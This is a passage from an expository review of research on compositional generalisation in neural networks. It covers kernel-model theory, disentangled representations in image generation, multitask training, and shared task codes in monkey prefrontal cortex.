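*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) presents a theory that may explain why links matter. The theory covers kernel models, in which the representation is fixed and training changes only the weights that read from it, much as in lazy training. It assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model's response to a new input is a sum of values, one for each familiar component and one for each partial combination that occurred in training.

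The following application to Zhang's tasks is an inference that neither paper tested. Let v be the value that each cue contributes to the choice of finger, with a total of +1 meaning "index" and −1 meaning "middle". Training on colour with the index finger and shape with the middle finger requires

v(colour) + v(index) = 1
v(shape) + v(middle) = −1

Nothing here shows the network that the finger depends on the motor cue. If both cues in each task get half the value, colour with the middle finger totals ½ − ½ = 0, and the network has no preference. Now add that task to the training set, so that v(colour) + v(middle) = −1. The three training tasks are linked, and they determine the answer for the fourth:

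v(shape) + v(index) = [v(shape) + v(middle)] − [v(colour) + v(middle)] + [v(colour) + v(index)] = −1 + 1 + 1 = 1

The total is 1 no matter how the model divides the values between the cues. A longer path between two cues would add more terms, each with its own error, which is consistent with accuracy falling as distance increases. Links could therefore change accuracy without changing how separately a layer encodes the cues.

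Even when addition can solve a task, the model may learn the wrong values. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, two items stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the model must output their sum. Training uses only pairs in which at least one number is 0. Suppose the layer encodes each item with a strength of 0.4 and the pair as a whole with a strength of 0.2. For the pair (3, 0), training divides the total of 3 in proportion to these strengths, giving 2 to the item "3" and 1 to the pair. For (0, 1), it gives 0.67 to the item "1" and 0.33 to the pair. The new pair (3, 1) has no learned value, so the model outputs 2 + 0.67 = 2.67 instead of 4.

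In general, the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of each item and p is how many numbers appear with every other number in training. Here S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86. If the layer doesn't encode pairs at all, S is 0.5 and m is 1. In this task, then, a more separate code leads directly to better generalisation.

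Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same pattern in convolutional networks that added two handwritten digits. Moving the digits further apart in the image made the networks' code more separate and brought their answers for new pairs closer to the true sums. The distance had no systematic effect on accuracy for familiar pairs, so the task had not simply become easier. The theory did not predict the exact size of the effect, because training changed the networks' representations.

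A task that switches with a cue needs more than separate components, because the effect of each feature has to depend on the cue. Suppose the example network had trained on every stimulus except the red circle. Under the colour cue, the correct answers are "left" for the red triangle and "right" for both blue shapes. Under the shape cue, they are "left" for both triangles and "right" for the blue circle. A network could answer "right" by default under the colour cue and "left" by default under the shape cue, which is correct in four of these six cases, and memorise the two exceptions. It would then get the red circle wrong under both cues.

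The hardest version of Lippl and Stachenfeld's switching task has the same structure, with six values for each feature. Kernel models scored either 0 or 100 per cent on the held-out combinations. They succeeded only if their representation encoded pairs, such as a cue with a feature, strongly enough relative to single components. Three kinds of deep image network scored below chance, but they scored above chance when the researchers held out fewer combinations, which made the shortcut less useful. A network can therefore generalise badly even when one of its layers clearly encodes the cue and the features as separate components.

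Kernel models also cannot solve every task by adding values. They can learn "and" and "or" but cannot generalise "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They would also fail if "name the hue" and "judge the colour" meant the same thing but blue had appeared only with the second wording, because they would have no value for blue combined with the first. Rich training overcame this limit on a related task, deciding whether two items belong to the same group, but it did not prevent the shortcut in the hardest switching task.

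### Separate codes that fail to combine

Image generation allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can give the network a code that keeps the underlying features perfectly separate and see whether the network combines them. Researchers in this field call codes that separate features disentangled.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct images that varied in features such as shape, size, rotation and position. In an easy test, the researchers divided the range of each of five features into three parts and left only one of the 243 combinations out of training. All the networks could reconstruct it, however disentangled their codes were. In a harder test, the researchers left out every image with a square on the right-hand side, but the training images still included squares on the left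 and other shapes on the right.

All the networks failed the harder test, and those with more disentangled codes did no better. Networks with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues then removed the part of the network that produces the code and supplied the true shape, size, rotation and position directly. This network also failed to draw the missing squares, so imperfect disentanglement cannot be the whole explanation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, a paper from August 2026, still describes the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear.

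*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to such a code in later layers. The networks had to draw a blurred spot at a given position (x, y), with separate input units encoding x and y. Training included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region of the image. Given a position in that region, the networks drew several spots, blending memorised training images that had the right x or the right y.

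To see how the code changed from layer to layer, the researchers measured

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

Here g_xx is the squared size of the change in the layer's activity when x changes slightly, g_yy is the same for y, and g_xy is the dot product of the two changes. The score is 1 if the changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. The score generally declined gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. The networks' drawings failed much more severely than either measure would suggest.

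Liang and colleagues then tried two ways of keeping x and y separate up to the output. In the first, the network learned an image-sized map for each value of x and each value of y. A penalty on complex maps pushed them towards simple stripes. Without any penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. Combining two penalties gave the lowest error on new positions.

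This experiment comes closest to changing only the representation, since the architecture and training images stayed the same. But a penalty that changes the representation also makes it harder for the network to memorise, so the experiment does not show which effect improved generalisation.

The second method added training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing a single value of x or y. With stripes and relatively few spots, networks learned to draw spots at new positions. The number of images needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the width of the image, whereas with spots alone it grew with the cube of the width. Doubling the width would therefore require about twice as many images when training included stripes and eight times as many when it did not. The stripes changed the training data as well as the representation, so this result is weaker evidence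 about the effect of the representation itself.

Both studies concern image features, and neither includes a task cue. Their results still apply to reasoning about cues, because a network could encode two cues separately in one layer and mix them again in the next. Anyone predicting generalisation from a separate code would have to check the later layers too.

### Learning many tasks at once

Training a network on several related tasks can turn a thoroughly mixed code into one that keeps the variables separate. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) mixed five variables into an input with about 190 effective dimensions. They then trained a network on several tasks at once. Each task had its own output and divided the inputs into two classes, separated by a flat surface in the space of the five variables.

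The researchers tested the last hidden layer by training a linear classifier on one half of that space and testing it on the other, as in the cross-condition test described earlier. When the network was trained on one task, the layer kept little besides the answer to that task. When it was trained on eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on the half it had not been trained on. When each task applied to only part of the space, the network needed 14 tasks for the classifier to reach the same accuracy.

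The reason is that all the tasks depend on the same five variables. A network trained on P tasks with D variables tends to strengthen roughly min(P, D) dimensions of its activity. Once P exceeds D, encoding the variables is an efficient way to serve all the tasks. Tasks that assigned small regions of the space to classes at random lacked this shared structure, and training on them alone did not produce a separate code. But a network trained on 15 ordinary tasks largely kept its separate code even when it was also trained on more than 45 of these random ones.

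The code helped with learning new tasks. After the network had trained on ten tasks, a new classifier needed few examples to learn another, and it did almost as well as one that received the five variables directly. Johnston and Fusi tested the classifier on that layer, so this is good evidence that the layer's format helps a simple classifier generalise. It is weaker evidence about switching between tasks, because the network had no cue and performed all its tasks at once. The new tasks also required some training, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested their networks on new tasks without any. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports a similar benefit in networks that do receive a cue. After an initial phase of training, these networks learned new tasks quickly by reconfiguring existing motifs.

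### Shared codes in monkeys

In a study by Tafazoli and colleagues, monkeys performed three tasks that shared components. They answered by looking at one of four targets, two on each of two diagonal axes. In one task they judged shape and answered on axis 1, in another they judged colour and answered on axis 1, and in the third they judged colour and answered on axis 2.

In monkey prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode the colour category in one colour task could also decode it in the other, although the two tasks required different eye movements. A classifier trained to decode the response direction in the shape task also worked in the colour task that used the same axis. In that colour task, the shared colour signal appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal. The strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the later response signal on axis 1,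 but not on axis 2. The brain therefore seemed to perform the task by linking two components that other tasks also used.

The use of these components depended on which task the monkeys believed they were doing. In some sequences, the monkeys did the shape task, then the colour task on axis 2, and then the colour task on axis 1. When they returned to axis 1, they seemed at first to expect the shape task again. As they worked out that colour now mattered, the colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64 to 69 per cent, while the shape classifier's fell from 53 to 49 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). A stronger colour-task signal before the stimulus appeared predicted a stronger colour signal afterwards. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that amplifying relevant information and suppressing irrelevant information lets tasks share a code without interfering with each other.

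Not every region used the same colour code in both colour tasks. Classifiers transferred less well between these tasks in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and inferior temporal cortex, and did not transfer significantly in the striatum. The response code was shared between tasks in all five regions. The researchers propose that the brain may use shared codes to generalise and task-specific codes to avoid interference.

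Nobody has yet tested whether the shared codes help monkeys perform a new task. The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, and the experiment did not include the fourth combination, judging the shape and answering on axis 2. That task would be a good test because the other three include all its components and overlap with one another. If the monkeys could perform it immediately, they would have generalised, and disrupting the shared code could then show whether they relied on it.
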